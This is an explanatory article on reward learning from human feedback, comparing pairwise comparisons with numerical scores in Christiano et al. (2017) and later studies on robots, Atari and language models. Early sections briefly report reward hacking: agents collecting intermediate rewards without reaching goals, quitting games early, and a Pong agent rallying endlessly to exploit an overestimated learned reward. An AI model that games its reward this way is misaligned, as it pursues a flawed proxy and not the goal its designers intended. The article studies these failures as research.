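# Comparisons versus scores for learning rewards in Christiano et al. (2017)

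## How can an agent learn a reward from comparisons or from scores?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to pursue a goal learned from people's judgements instead of one written by a programmer. People can judge which of two pieces of behaviour is better, or they can give each piece a numerical score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, bases its method on comparisons. It also reports a small experiment that replaced the comparisons with exact numerical scores. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, while on Atari video games neither was consistently better.

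### Why learn a reward at all?

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts) learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to make the total reward over time as large as possible. The reward alone defines the task. An Atari game already keeps score, so the score can serve as the reward. For a robot that should scramble an egg, someone has to build the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and a formula that roughly matches the intention can give high reward to behaviour nobody wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) lists examples, including agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

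People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither define nor demonstrate. The standard example is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one evaluator taught the robot to do this with about 900 judgements in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, but judged the resulting flip much less elegant.

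An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so giving it rewards directly would take far too much of a person's time. (The backflip took about 70 hours of simulated time.) Instead, the person labels a tiny part of the behaviour, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns from those labels to predict how good any given step is. The agent then trains on the predictions.

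Learning from ratings and learning from comparisons both predate the 2017 paper. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, described TAMER, in which a trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, which the program converts to numbers. A model learns to predict the number each action would earn, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had an expert compare each new demonstration with the best one so far. A couple of dozen such rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small test problems. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used comparisons between shorter snippets that both began from the same state, though a program made the comparisons in their experiments.

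Christiano and colleagues mostly added scale. Their robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and their Atari agents worked from screen images without hand-designed features. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times the human effort, because a clip of a second or two takes much less time to judge than a whole run.

### The 2017 training loop

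The agent starts with a random policy. The software cuts the agent's behaviour into clips, which last 1.5 seconds for the robots (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 1.7 seconds for Atari (25 steps). A quarter of all the robotics comparisons and the first 500 Atari comparisons use clips from this untrained policy, which gives the reward model its initial training data.

Next the software chooses which pairs of clips to send for labeling. The method normally keeps three reward models, each trained on a different random resample of the labels, and averages their outputs. For every pair it sends out, the software draws about ten candidate pairs and favors those for which the three models' predictions vary most. Christiano et al. (2017) call this a crude approximation to asking the most informative question, and on some tasks it made performance worse.

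A person then watches the two clips and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". Contractors were told to pick the clip in which better things happen, and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The software discards every "can't tell" and records a tie as half a vote for each clip.

In many of the experiments, a program compared the clips instead of a person. The benchmark tasks have true reward functions, which the researchers hid from the agent but made available to this program. The program, a synthetic oracle, adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total, or labels the pair a tie if the totals are equal. (On Atari, it is fairly common for both clips to contain no reward, but ties never made up a large majority of the labels.) Using the oracle makes runs easier to repeat. It also removes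 human error, so the results are evidence about the learning method and only very indirectly about how well people label.

The reward model is refitted as labels come in, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards. Labelling, refitting and policy training run in parallel, so the agent never waits for a label. Labelling continues at a decreasing rate, which on the robotics tasks falls to half its initial value after two million steps and to a third after four million.

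People have to keep giving feedback during training, because an improving agent keeps reaching situations unlike any they have labelled. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, describe what can happen when feedback ends early. The reward model sometimes overestimates the reward in unfamiliar situations, and the agent learns to pursue that mistaken reward. In Pong, one agent learned to hit the ball back and forth forever without trying to win the point.

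### Fitting the reward model to comparisons

The reward model outputs a number for each step, whereas a label concerns a whole clip. To connect them, add up the predicted rewards over the steps of each clip. Call the sums S1 and S2. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, then gives the probability that the labeller prefers the first clip:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(S1) / (exp(S1) + exp(S2))

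Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(S1) gives 1 / (1 + exp(S2 − S1)), so the probability depends only on the difference between the sums. Likewise, the gap between two players' chess ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the sums are 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is 7.389, exp(1) is 2.718, and the probability is 7.389 / 10.107, or 0.731. People sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious, and this formula would give such mistakes almost no probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, with either clip equally likely to be chosen. The prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5, which is 0.708.

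Training compares these predictions with the actual answers through the cross-entropy loss. For one pair it is

loss = −[m1 × ln P(1 preferred to 2) + m2 × ln P(2 preferred to 1)]

where m1 and m2 are 1 and 0 if the labeller chose the first clip, 0 and 1 for the second, and one half each for a tie. The total loss is the sum over all labelled pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.345 if the labeller did choose the first clip and 1.231 if the labeller chose the second. Each update raises the predicted rewards in the preferred clip and lowers them in the other one, while a tie pulls the two sums together. The 10% assumption also limits the damage from a slip. Since no predicted probability can fall below 0.05, a single answer can add at most about 3.0 to the loss. Under the plain formula, a wrong answer about two clips whose sums differ by 10 would add 10.

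A single comparison doesn't show which step made one clip better than the other. The reward model can learn this only because similar steps appear in many clips, some preferred and some rejected.

### Fitting the reward model to scores

Score regression keeps the same network and the same sums but changes the label. The label is now one clip's total reward, and the loss is the squared difference:

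loss = (predicted total − true total)²

If the reward model predicts a total of 2 for a clip that earned 5, the loss is (5 − 2)² = 9. In the 2017 experiment, this condition is called "target", and the oracle reported each clip's exact total.

El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already used this approach on whole runs of behaviour. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features, treated an expert's scores as noisy readings of the total reward, and found the weights by ordinary least squares. They proved that the squared error of the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of scored runs. They also explain that one cannot simply give the agent the score as its reward at the end of a run, because two very different runs, of different lengths, can finish in the same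 state with similar scores. Their simulated scores contained random noise, and they rounded them to whole numbers because real experts often have to use an integer scale. The 2017 oracle's scores had no added noise or rounding, so they were better than any that a person could supply.

### Order, level and size

Changing the true totals without changing their order changes the score-regression loss but not the comparison loss. Suppose the reward model predicts 2 and 1 for a pair of clips whose true totals are 5 and 4. The oracle picks the first clip, as the model predicts, and the comparison loss is 0.345. Score regression gives a squared error of 9 for each clip, 18 altogether, although the predicted order and gap are right. If the true totals are instead 20 and 10, the oracle still picks the first clip and the comparison loss is still 0.345, but the squared errors add up to 405.

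Exact totals give more information than comparisons from the oracle, because they fix the level of the reward (what counts as zero) and its size as well as the order of the runs. For example, 700 exact totals settle the order of all 244,650 possible pairs. El Asri and colleagues counted this as an advantage of scores, since each scored run is implicitly compared with all the others.

Enough comparisons can also reveal the relative sizes of rewards, because each one compares the total rewards of two clips. If a clip with three steps of one kind is preferred to a clip with a single step of another kind, and the remaining steps are worth nothing, then the second kind of step is worth less than three of the first. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much can be learned in an idealised case,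 with unlimited, error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length. In some environments, these comparisons determine the reward of every possible step up to a single multiplying factor, while in others they determine little more than how the steps rank.

A labeller who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who does not. If people erred at the rates in the Bradley–Terry formula, they would choose the worse clip more often when the two clips were closer in value, so the frequency of their mistakes would show the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues prove this, but they stress that it depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on seeing each pair many times. The synthetic oracle makes no errors, so its answers don't provide this information.

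How much the missing information matters depends on what the reward is for. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a correct order is enough if the reward is only used to pick the best of several candidate responses. A correct order is also enough for TAMER's agent, which just takes the action with the highest prediction. An agent that adds up rewards over many steps in a partly random environment may have to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one, which requires knowing their relative sizes.

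The agent does not need to know the reward's level or overall scale, and comparisons determine neither. Adding the same constant to every step's reward raises S1 and S2 equally, because the clips in a pair have the same length, so the constant cancels. The constant is also harmless to the agent as long as the agent cannot change how long an episode lasts. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes for another reason, which was that an early ending reveals information about the task. Doubling every predicted reward does not change the order of the rewards. With an error-free oracle, doubling also lowers the loss on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. For example, if the sums go from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2, the plain Bradley–Terry probability of the correct choice rises from 0.731 to 0.881. The main limit on this growth in scale is regularisation, a penalty on large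 weights in the network.

An arbitrary reward scale would still disrupt the agent's training, because it affects the size of each policy update and the weight of the reward relative to the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping actions varied. The method therefore normalises the predicted rewards before the agent receives them, shifting them to an average of zero and rescaling them to a fixed standard deviation. This was 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari, where the smaller value let the researchers keep the settings they used with the real game reward. The paper describes normalisation as a general step and makes no exception for score regression. If it applied there too, the agent never received the absolute level and scale of the exact totals, so any benefit from the richer labels had to come from better relative sizes.

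## What did the ablation test, and why did exact scores do worse on robots?

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than scores. A synthetic oracle is perfectly consistent with either kind of label, so the researchers used one to test how the choice of label affects the learning itself. This test was an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much that part matters.

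### The experiment

The ablation replaced comparisons with score regression, which trained the reward model on the oracle's exact totals. Each robotics run used 700 synthetic labels, and the published curves average five runs. Each Atari run used 5,500 labels, and the curves average three runs, except the score-regression curve for BeamRider, which averages two. The researchers measured success by the true reward the agent earned.

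The other ablations used randomly chosen clips, trained one reward model instead of three, collected all labels at the start, dropped the penalty on large weights, or (for robots only) cut clips to a single step. They all kept the comparison labels, so only the score-regression condition tests comparisons against scores.

The ablation compared score regression with the full method, which nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight robotics tasks with 700 comparisons from the oracle.

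### The results

On the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that "predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores". On Atari, the two methods' performance differed significantly, but neither was consistently better. The evidence is a set of learning curves, which plot the true reward against training time. The paper gives no table of final scores and says little else about the outcome.

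The paper also reports no statistical test, so "significantly" probably just means "by a lot". Two or three runs per curve are few, especially since the researchers observed that training tended to be less stable on learned rewards than on the true reward. Some of the differences between individual Atari games could be chance. The robotics result looks firmer because the researchers describe a large advantage across the robotics tasks as a group.

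Some summaries overstate the result. The Vitalab website's review of Christiano et al. says that comparisons were almost always better, with the Atari game Breakout as the only exception. That would mean comparisons won on six of the seven Atari games, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own conclusion that neither method won consistently. The paper's introduction is even more cautious, describing comparisons as "equally useful for learning human preferences".

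### The scale of the rewards

The robotics result is surprising because exact totals contain more information than comparisons. Christiano and colleagues think exact scores probably did worse because the scale of the rewards varies substantially on these tasks, which complicates the regression. They say predicting comparisons smooths the problem, but they did not test this explanation separately.

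The scores probably contained enough information to learn the reward, at least on the simpler robots. The researchers note that all the robotics rewards are second-degree polynomials of the input features, so a simpler method than a neural network could have learned them. A second-degree polynomial in 11 features has 78 coefficients. If the reward has that form, exact totals for 78 suitably varied clips are enough to solve for every coefficient, and the experiment supplied 700 labels. Robots with many more features would need far more clips. The neural network probably had difficulty learning from the totals.

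With the squared-error loss, larger errors produce larger corrections. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training adjusts the prediction, is twice the error. If an untrained reward model predicts 0 for every clip, the slope is 4 for a clip with a true total of 2 and 200 for a clip with a true total of 100. With the comparison loss, the slope with respect to the difference between the two clips' predicted totals never exceeds 1, however far apart the true totals are.

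van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, worked out what large targets do to a network with several layers. In plain gradient descent, doubling the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers, and large updates can knock the network into a region where its errors are high. They add that in reinforcement learning the targets can change in size as the agent improves, so nobody can choose a suitable step size in advance. Some optimisers rescale their updates and would soften this effect. The 2017 paper does not name the optimiser that trained the reward model, so it's unclear how much of this analysis carries over.

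"The scale of rewards varies" could mean several things. The eight tasks may have rewards of different typical sizes, which makes it hard to use the same training settings for all of them. Within a task, reward totals may grow as the robot learns to move faster. Some clips may also have much larger totals than others at the same point in training. The paper doesn't say which of these the researchers meant, and the remedies differ.

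### Why Atari was different

Atari scores vary even more than robotics rewards. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible score ranges from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Researchers usually handle this with reward clipping, which limits each step's reward to between -1 and 1.

Reward clipping goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), in which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained agents on the same seven games that the 2017 paper uses. During training they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with -1. This limited the size of the error signal and let them use one learning rate for several games. They acknowledged that it could hurt performance, because the agent can no longer tell a large reward from a small one. *The Formalism-Implementation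 Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) gives the example of rewards of 1 and 1,000, which become identical to the agent. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, which clipping reduces to 1.

Christiano and colleagues clipped their Atari rewards too, and say that the reward model therefore "effectively only predicted the sign". This applies to a single step. The oracle scored a whole clip by summing the rewards from its 25 steps, so (apart from a penalty discussed below) the score was the number of steps with a gain minus the number with a loss. These totals can't exceed 25 and are usually much smaller, so the regression has no very large targets to fit.

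The scale explanation partly fits the Atari results, where reward clipping removed the large differences in scale and comparisons no longer had a consistent advantage. It doesn't explain why the two methods still differed so much on individual games. The robot and Atari experiments also differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of clipping. The Atari agents learned from images, used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and had almost eight times as many labels, and their video clips often tied at zero reward. A direct test would have repeated the Atari runs without reward clipping.

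The clipped totals were also easy to fit and still more informative than comparisons, yet score regression did not win consistently.

Christiano and colleagues rejected clipping as a solution for the robots because the relative size of the rewards matters to learning in those tasks. Clipping would also destroy much of the rewards' order. If every speed above some threshold earned a reward of 1, a robot would have no reason to go faster than the threshold. A comparison doesn't give the size of a reward either, but a person can still rank a video of a fast robot above one of a slightly slower robot, and many such rankings together constrain the sizes.

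### An example with four clips

A made-up example shows the effect of scale. Four clips have true totals of 1, 2, 100 and 110, and two reward models make the following predictions.

| Clip | True total | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| D | 110 | 110 | 100 |

Model X is wrong by 1 on clips A and B and right on C and D, so its mean squared error is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Model Y is right on A and B but 10 too low on C and D, so its mean squared error is (0 + 0 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 50. Under score regression, model X's error is therefore 100 times lower than model Y's, although X wrongly ranks A above B and Y ranks every clip correctly.

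Now suppose the oracle compares A with B and C with D. Both models predict a gap of 10 between C and D in the right direction, which adds almost nothing to the comparison loss. They disagree about A and B. Model X gives the correct answer a probability of 0.269, for a loss of 1.313, and model Y gives it 0.731, for a loss of 0.313. Averaged over the two pairs, the loss is about 0.66 for X and 0.16 for Y, so the comparison loss prefers Y. (With the paper's assumption that 10% of answers are random, the averages are about 0.64 and 0.20.)

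An agent that starts out badly would do better with model Y. At first, all of its behaviour looks like clips A and B, and model X would reward it for the worse of the two. It might never reach the behaviour in C and D, where X is accurate. X's error would do less harm to an agent that already behaves well.

### What comparisons leave out

A third model, Z, predicts 1, 2, 12 and 22. The gaps within the two pairs are the same as in model Y, so its comparison loss is also about 0.16. But Z puts clip C only 10 above clip B, when the true difference is 98, and its mean squared error is 3,872.

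Adding a comparison between B and C would barely help. Model Z already gives the correct answer a probability above 0.9999, so increasing the predicted gap from 10 to 98 would hardly change the loss. To learn that C is so much better, the reward model would need other evidence, such as comparisons with clips that lie in between.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a case in which error-free comparisons can't identify the best policy. An agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0 or a risky action that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. Whatever the size of the prize, the comparisons rank winning first, the safe action second and losing last. But the agent should play safe if the prize is 5, because the risky action is then worth -2.5 on average, and take the risk if the prize is 20, which raises the average to 5. Score regression would distinguish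 the two cases, provided that the network could fit the scores.

The robotics result suggests that the difficulty of fitting exact totals outweighed this advantage on those tasks. The reverse could be true on a task where success depends on weighing rare, large rewards against common, small ones.

### Other possible causes

The ablation replaced comparisons between pairs of clips with a score for each clip, replaced the cross-entropy loss with squared error, and exposed the reward model to the raw scale of the scores. Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show which one worsened the results on the robot tasks.

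An obvious variant would have been to standardise the scores before fitting the reward model, by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Van Hasselt and colleagues at DeepMind had already proposed a method, Pop-Art, that can do this while the scores keep changing. It keeps a running estimate of the average and spread of the targets and rescales them accordingly. Whenever the scaling changes, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that existing predictions stay the same. On Atari, this let them stop clipping rewards without reducing overall performance. The 2017 paper reports normalising the reward model's outputs, but doesn't mention standardising the scores the model learned from.

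Standardising would help if the problem was the overall size of the targets, or a change in their size during training, but not if it was large differences between clips. In the four-clip example, standardising divides both models' mean squared errors by about 2,691, so under score regression model X's error is still 100 times smaller than the other model's.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies another variant, which keeps the exact scores but trains on pairs. It compares ordinary score regression with difference regression, which predicts the difference between two scores. Both methods use numerical labels and squared error. On the four clips, model Y has the lower error under difference regression because it gets both gaps exactly right, while model X gets the first gap wrong by 2. In this example, training on pairs is enough to reverse the ranking of the two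 models, even with exact scores. But difference regression is still sensitive to the size of the gaps. If model Y predicted 110 for clip D instead of 100, its gap between C and D would be wrong by 10, and X would again have the lower error, though Y would still have the lower comparison loss.

Lee and colleagues find that neither score regression nor difference regression is better in general. They study prompts that each have several possible answers. If something about a prompt raises or lowers the scores of all its answers, taking differences cancels that shift. Without such a shift, score regression did better in every simulated test that had any informative pairs. In an experiment with language-model answers, difference regression did better once each prompt had at least 64 scored answers. The 2017 clips almost never started from the same state, so they may not benefit from this cancellation.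 Lee and colleagues also leave open whether their results extend to the Bradley–Terry loss.

A ranking loss can also be computed from numerical scores, as *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) does with rated behaviour. The 2017 ablation didn't test this, so it can't separate the benefit of asking for comparisons from the benefit of a loss that depends mostly on order.

It's also unclear whether the two conditions used the same number of clips. Each comparison label covers two clips, so 700 comparisons can cover up to 1,400. The paper doesn't specify whether a "label" in the score-regression condition is the total for one clip or the totals for both clips in a pair. If it is the total for one clip, score regression had half as many clips to learn from. The documentation of *rl-teacher*, an open-source implementation of the method, doesn't settle this because it describes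 only comparison labels.

Regularisation may have worsened the results of score regression, though this is conjecture. The method adjusts its penalty on large weights to keep the loss on held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A network generally needs larger weights to output totals in the hundreds than to put clips in the right order. The paper doesn't report any separate tuning for score regression, so it may have used settings that suited comparisons better.

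Changes to the tasks may also have widened the range of scores. Several of the original robotics tasks end an episode when the robot falls over. The researchers instead let the episode continue and added a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions, so clips could show a fallen robot collecting penalties. If the penalties were large, the squared error would have depended mainly on predicting falls and little on small differences in walking speed. This too is conjecture, because the paper gives neither the size of the penalties nor the range of total scores. The Atari oracle also used a penalty in place of episode ends in every game except Pong.

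Finally, the ablation measures the agent's performance, which only indirectly reflects the reward model's accuracy. With 1,400 comparisons, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave positive values to behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. In the conference version, they also mention two other possible causes, small changes in the relative scale of the rewards and the entropy bonus. If comparisons tend to produce rewards that are easier to learn from, they could beat score regression even when their predictions are less accurate. In the conference's published reviews (NIPS, 2017), one reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one, and another found the researchers' explanation unsatisfying. None of the three reviewers discussed the score-regression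 result.

An oracle, not a person, gave the scores in this experiment. Human ratings would have been less accurate than the oracle's totals, but their range would have been much less of a problem, because someone rating clips from 1 to 10 can't give a label of 110.

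## Have later experiments found the same?

None of the later experiments described here reruns the 2017 ablation exactly. The 2017 oracle gave exact totals, which could be any size, while most later tests use ratings on a fixed scale such as 1 to 10. Methods that learn from such ratings have usually matched or beaten methods that learn from comparisons. This doesn't contradict the 2017 result, because a fixed scale removes the large differences in size that Christiano and colleagues used to explain it.

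In an early follow-up, *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games. On most of them, the rewards learned from a synthetic oracle's comparisons tracked the true reward reasonably well, so the comparisons must have conveyed a good deal about the sizes of rewards as well as their order. The experiment did not test comparisons against scores, so it can't show which would have worked better.

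### The nearest test

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of human feedback in ten environments: six walking, hopping or swimming robots, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. For each environment they collected five separate datasets, each with 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps from agents at various stages of training. A program converted each clip's total reward into a rating from 1 to 10, and they trained one reward model on these ratings using squared error. They trained another on the program's comparisons between pairs of clips, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

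Apart from the rating scale, this work differs from the 2017 experiments in three main ways. The researchers collected all the labels before training the agent, whereas the 2017 method kept collecting labels during training. They had 10,000 clips, while the 2017 robotics runs had 700 labels. Some of their agents received predicted rewards that had not been normalised, so the level and scale of the ratings could affect what those agents learned.

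The ratings lose detail because the program divides the range of totals into ten bands of equal width. In the earlier example of four clips with totals of 1, 2, 100 and 110, each band is 10.9 wide, so clips A and B both get a rating of 1, and C and D both get a 10. The ratings keep the large gap between the two pairs but lose the order within each pair. The comparisons also lose detail, because Metz and colleagues left out pairs whose totals differed by less than a tenth of the standard deviation. That threshold is 5.2 here, so they would drop the comparison of A with B but keep the comparison of C with D.

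In the main experiment, other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, which Metz and colleagues describe as "challenging the presumed superiority of comparative feedback". They don't say whether ratings or comparisons did better in each environment, and they plot learning curves but give no table of final scores. The paper gives no evidence of the large, general advantage for comparisons that the 2017 paper reports on robots.

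The best results generally came from labels on single steps. The program sorted similar steps into clusters and labelled each cluster with its average true reward. One reward model learned these averages by squared error, another learned from comparisons between clusters, and both did well. The averages have no fixed scale, so squared error can evidently work without one. However, an average over single steps is much smaller than a total over 50 steps, and with single-step labels the reward model doesn't have to work out which of the 50 steps earned the reward.

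Two smaller results do favour comparisons. In a preliminary experiment on one robot, HalfCheetah, the researchers averaged the outputs of several reward models, as the 2017 method does. With comparisons, averaging made the agent perform as well as one trained on the true reward, but with ratings it made the agent worse. The researchers also reran the main experiment with fewer labels. Comparisons held up relatively well, while the results from ratings dropped noticeably. This could help explain the 2017 result, which used relatively few labels (700). But the evidence is weak, because the researchers set the rating bands using the full dataset, which they warn may have affected the smaller samples.

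Adding random errors to the labels did not clearly favour ratings or comparisons. On HalfCheetah and Walker, rewards learned from either type of label lost more of their correlation with the true reward than rewards learned from cluster averages did. Moderate errors sometimes improved the agent's performance.

### Losses designed for ratings

A reward model can also learn from ratings by treating them as classes rather than as numbers to reproduce. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a person sorts clips into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The software rescales the reward model's predicted totals to run from 0 to 1 and divides this range into one band per class, placing the edges so that each band holds as many clips as the person put in that class. A clip's predicted probability of belonging to a class is highest when its total falls in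 the middle of that class's band. Training uses a cross-entropy loss to compare these probabilities with the person's ratings, so it doesn't use the size of the true totals.

With simulated ratings, the outcome depended on the number of classes. On a two-legged walking robot, ratings worked better than comparisons when there were five or six classes. On a four-legged robot, ratings worked better than comparisons with two or three classes, and adding more made them worse. White and colleagues suspect that their evenly spaced class boundaries caused this. Someone using the method on a new task wouldn't know in advance how many classes to choose.

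White and colleagues also ran a study in which 20 people each spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order. On the two tasks with a measurable reward, ratings did about as well as comparisons or better. Participants gave 14.0 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons, but because each comparison covers two clips, they judged more clips per minute when comparing (about 17). The ratings had only two classes, so the study provides little evidence about finer numerical scores. Each task also had only seven people, and one of them got a very poor result with ratings on the Cheetah robot, which pulled down the average.

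*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* points out a flaw in this loss, which pushes the predicted totals of all the clips in a class towards the middle of the band, even if some clips are better than others. The paper's method, R4, only penalises putting the classes in the wrong order. At each training step, the software draws one clip from every class, ranks the clips by predicted total, and takes the squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating. Suppose that clips rated 0, 1 and 2 have predicted totals of 5, 3 and 40. Their ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. If the last total were 4,000, the ranks and the loss would be the same, so R4 uses squared error without its sensitivity to scale. Exact ranks change in sudden jumps, which gives training no slope to follow, so R4 uses a smooth approximation.

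The paper tests R4 on six simulated robot tasks against White's method and three methods that learn from comparisons, with simulated feedback and five runs each. It reports that R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods on three tasks and reached higher final returns than all of them on four. The detailed results support the claim about speed less well, because R4's advantage over the whole learning curve is significant against every other method, by the paper's own threshold, on only one task, in which a humanoid robot learns to stand.

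R4 had a higher average final return than every comparison method on all six tasks, often by a large margin. On the humanoid task, R4 reached 537 and the best comparison method reached 30. The smallest gap was on a walking task, where R4 averaged 737 and the best comparison method averaged 627, with standard deviations of 173 and 199. If those figures come from five runs each, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.4. The paper reports 0.005, so its test probably treated episodes from the same run as independent.

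R4 also differs from the comparison methods in more than its labels and loss. It collects more of its feedback early in training and chooses clips differently, although removing these changes made little difference in two of the three tasks where the researchers tested this. The simulated ratings were also unusually fine at the bottom of the scale. On the walking task, the ratings started with 16 classes, from bands 10 points wide for the worst behaviour to a band 200 points wide for the best. This gives the reward model detailed information about the poor behaviour that an untrained agent produces. The comparison methods, however, had the advantage of seeing twice as many clips, because every method received the same number of labels and each comparison covers two clips.

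R4's study with real people can't show whether ratings or comparisons work better, because its eight participants gave only ratings. In that study, R4 did better than White's method on both tasks. Neither paper tested score regression on exact totals, but their results show that ratings can compete with comparisons when the loss function suits ratings.

### Language models

A reward model for a language model usually gives one score to a whole answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a project led by Nvidia, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings and comparisons for the same pairs of answers. Annotators rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale, coded as 0 to 4. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them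 on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks. In each task, the reward model should give the better of two answers the higher score.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---:|
| Score regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Score regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated network weights | 94.1 |

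The weighted version multiplies the comparison loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a pair marked "much better" counts as much as three pairs marked "slightly better". This weighting nearly closed the gap between comparisons and ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the type of label matters little as long as training uses all the information in it. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, because the researchers tested up to four saved versions of the reward model for each method and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score.

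Wang and colleagues also reversed the order of the combined method, starting score regression from the Bradley–Terry model. This reached only 92.2, worse than score regression alone. They think the cause was a mismatch in scale. The Bradley–Terry model's outputs ranged from about -35 to 5, while the ratings ran from 0 to 4, so the squared errors were extremely large at first. They didn't test this explanation, but it resembles the one Christiano and colleagues gave for the robots.

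Comparisons also captured distinctions that the ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This extra information seems to have helped. The combined method's score fell from 93.7 to 92.9 when the researchers replaced its real comparisons with ones derived from the ratings.

The annotators' agreement depended heavily on filtering. The researchers measured it with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The raw comparisons, including their strength, scored 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar judgments for each pair, and dropping pairs where those three were still far apart, raised this to 0.843. Dropping pairs with no clear overall preference raised it to 0.878. The helpfulness ratings scored 0.791, but these figures don't show that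 people naturally agree more on comparisons, because the comparisons scored higher than the ratings only after filtering.

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, used the same two sets of labels to train reward models from 40 smaller language models, with up to about 10 billion parameters. Score regression beat plain Bradley–Terry on 37 of the 40, by an average of 13 points on RewardBench. The researchers say the gap is much smaller for stronger models, but their detailed results don't show this clearly. One of their two examples, gemma-2-9b-it, has an above-average gap of 15.8 points. The largest gap, 28.2 points, was for Falcon3-10B-Instruct, which has the third-best regression score. The three models on which Bradley–Terry won include two of the smallest.

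Many of the Bradley–Terry models in this study did only slightly better than guessing, which would score about 50. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 scored 54.5 with Bradley–Terry and 78.9 with score regression. Ahrabian and colleagues report that Bradley–Terry training was less stable and overfitted much more than score regression. Score regression also had more information. It used ratings of five qualities for each answer, which the researchers combined using the weights that best predicted a separate set of human comparisons. The Bradley–Terry models were trained only on which answer was better, without the strength of preference that had helped in Wang's experiment.

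RewardBench tests only whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a language model trained on the reward will improve. In experiments on robots, Metz and colleagues found that how well an agent performed was only weakly related to how closely its learned reward matched the true one. On the four-legged Ant robot, learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward but the agents did poorly, while on Humanoid the correlation was lower and some agents came close to expert performance. The training algorithm matters too. Wang and colleagues used their best reward model to train a language model with two algorithms, and it scored 58.6 with one and 85.0 with the other on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

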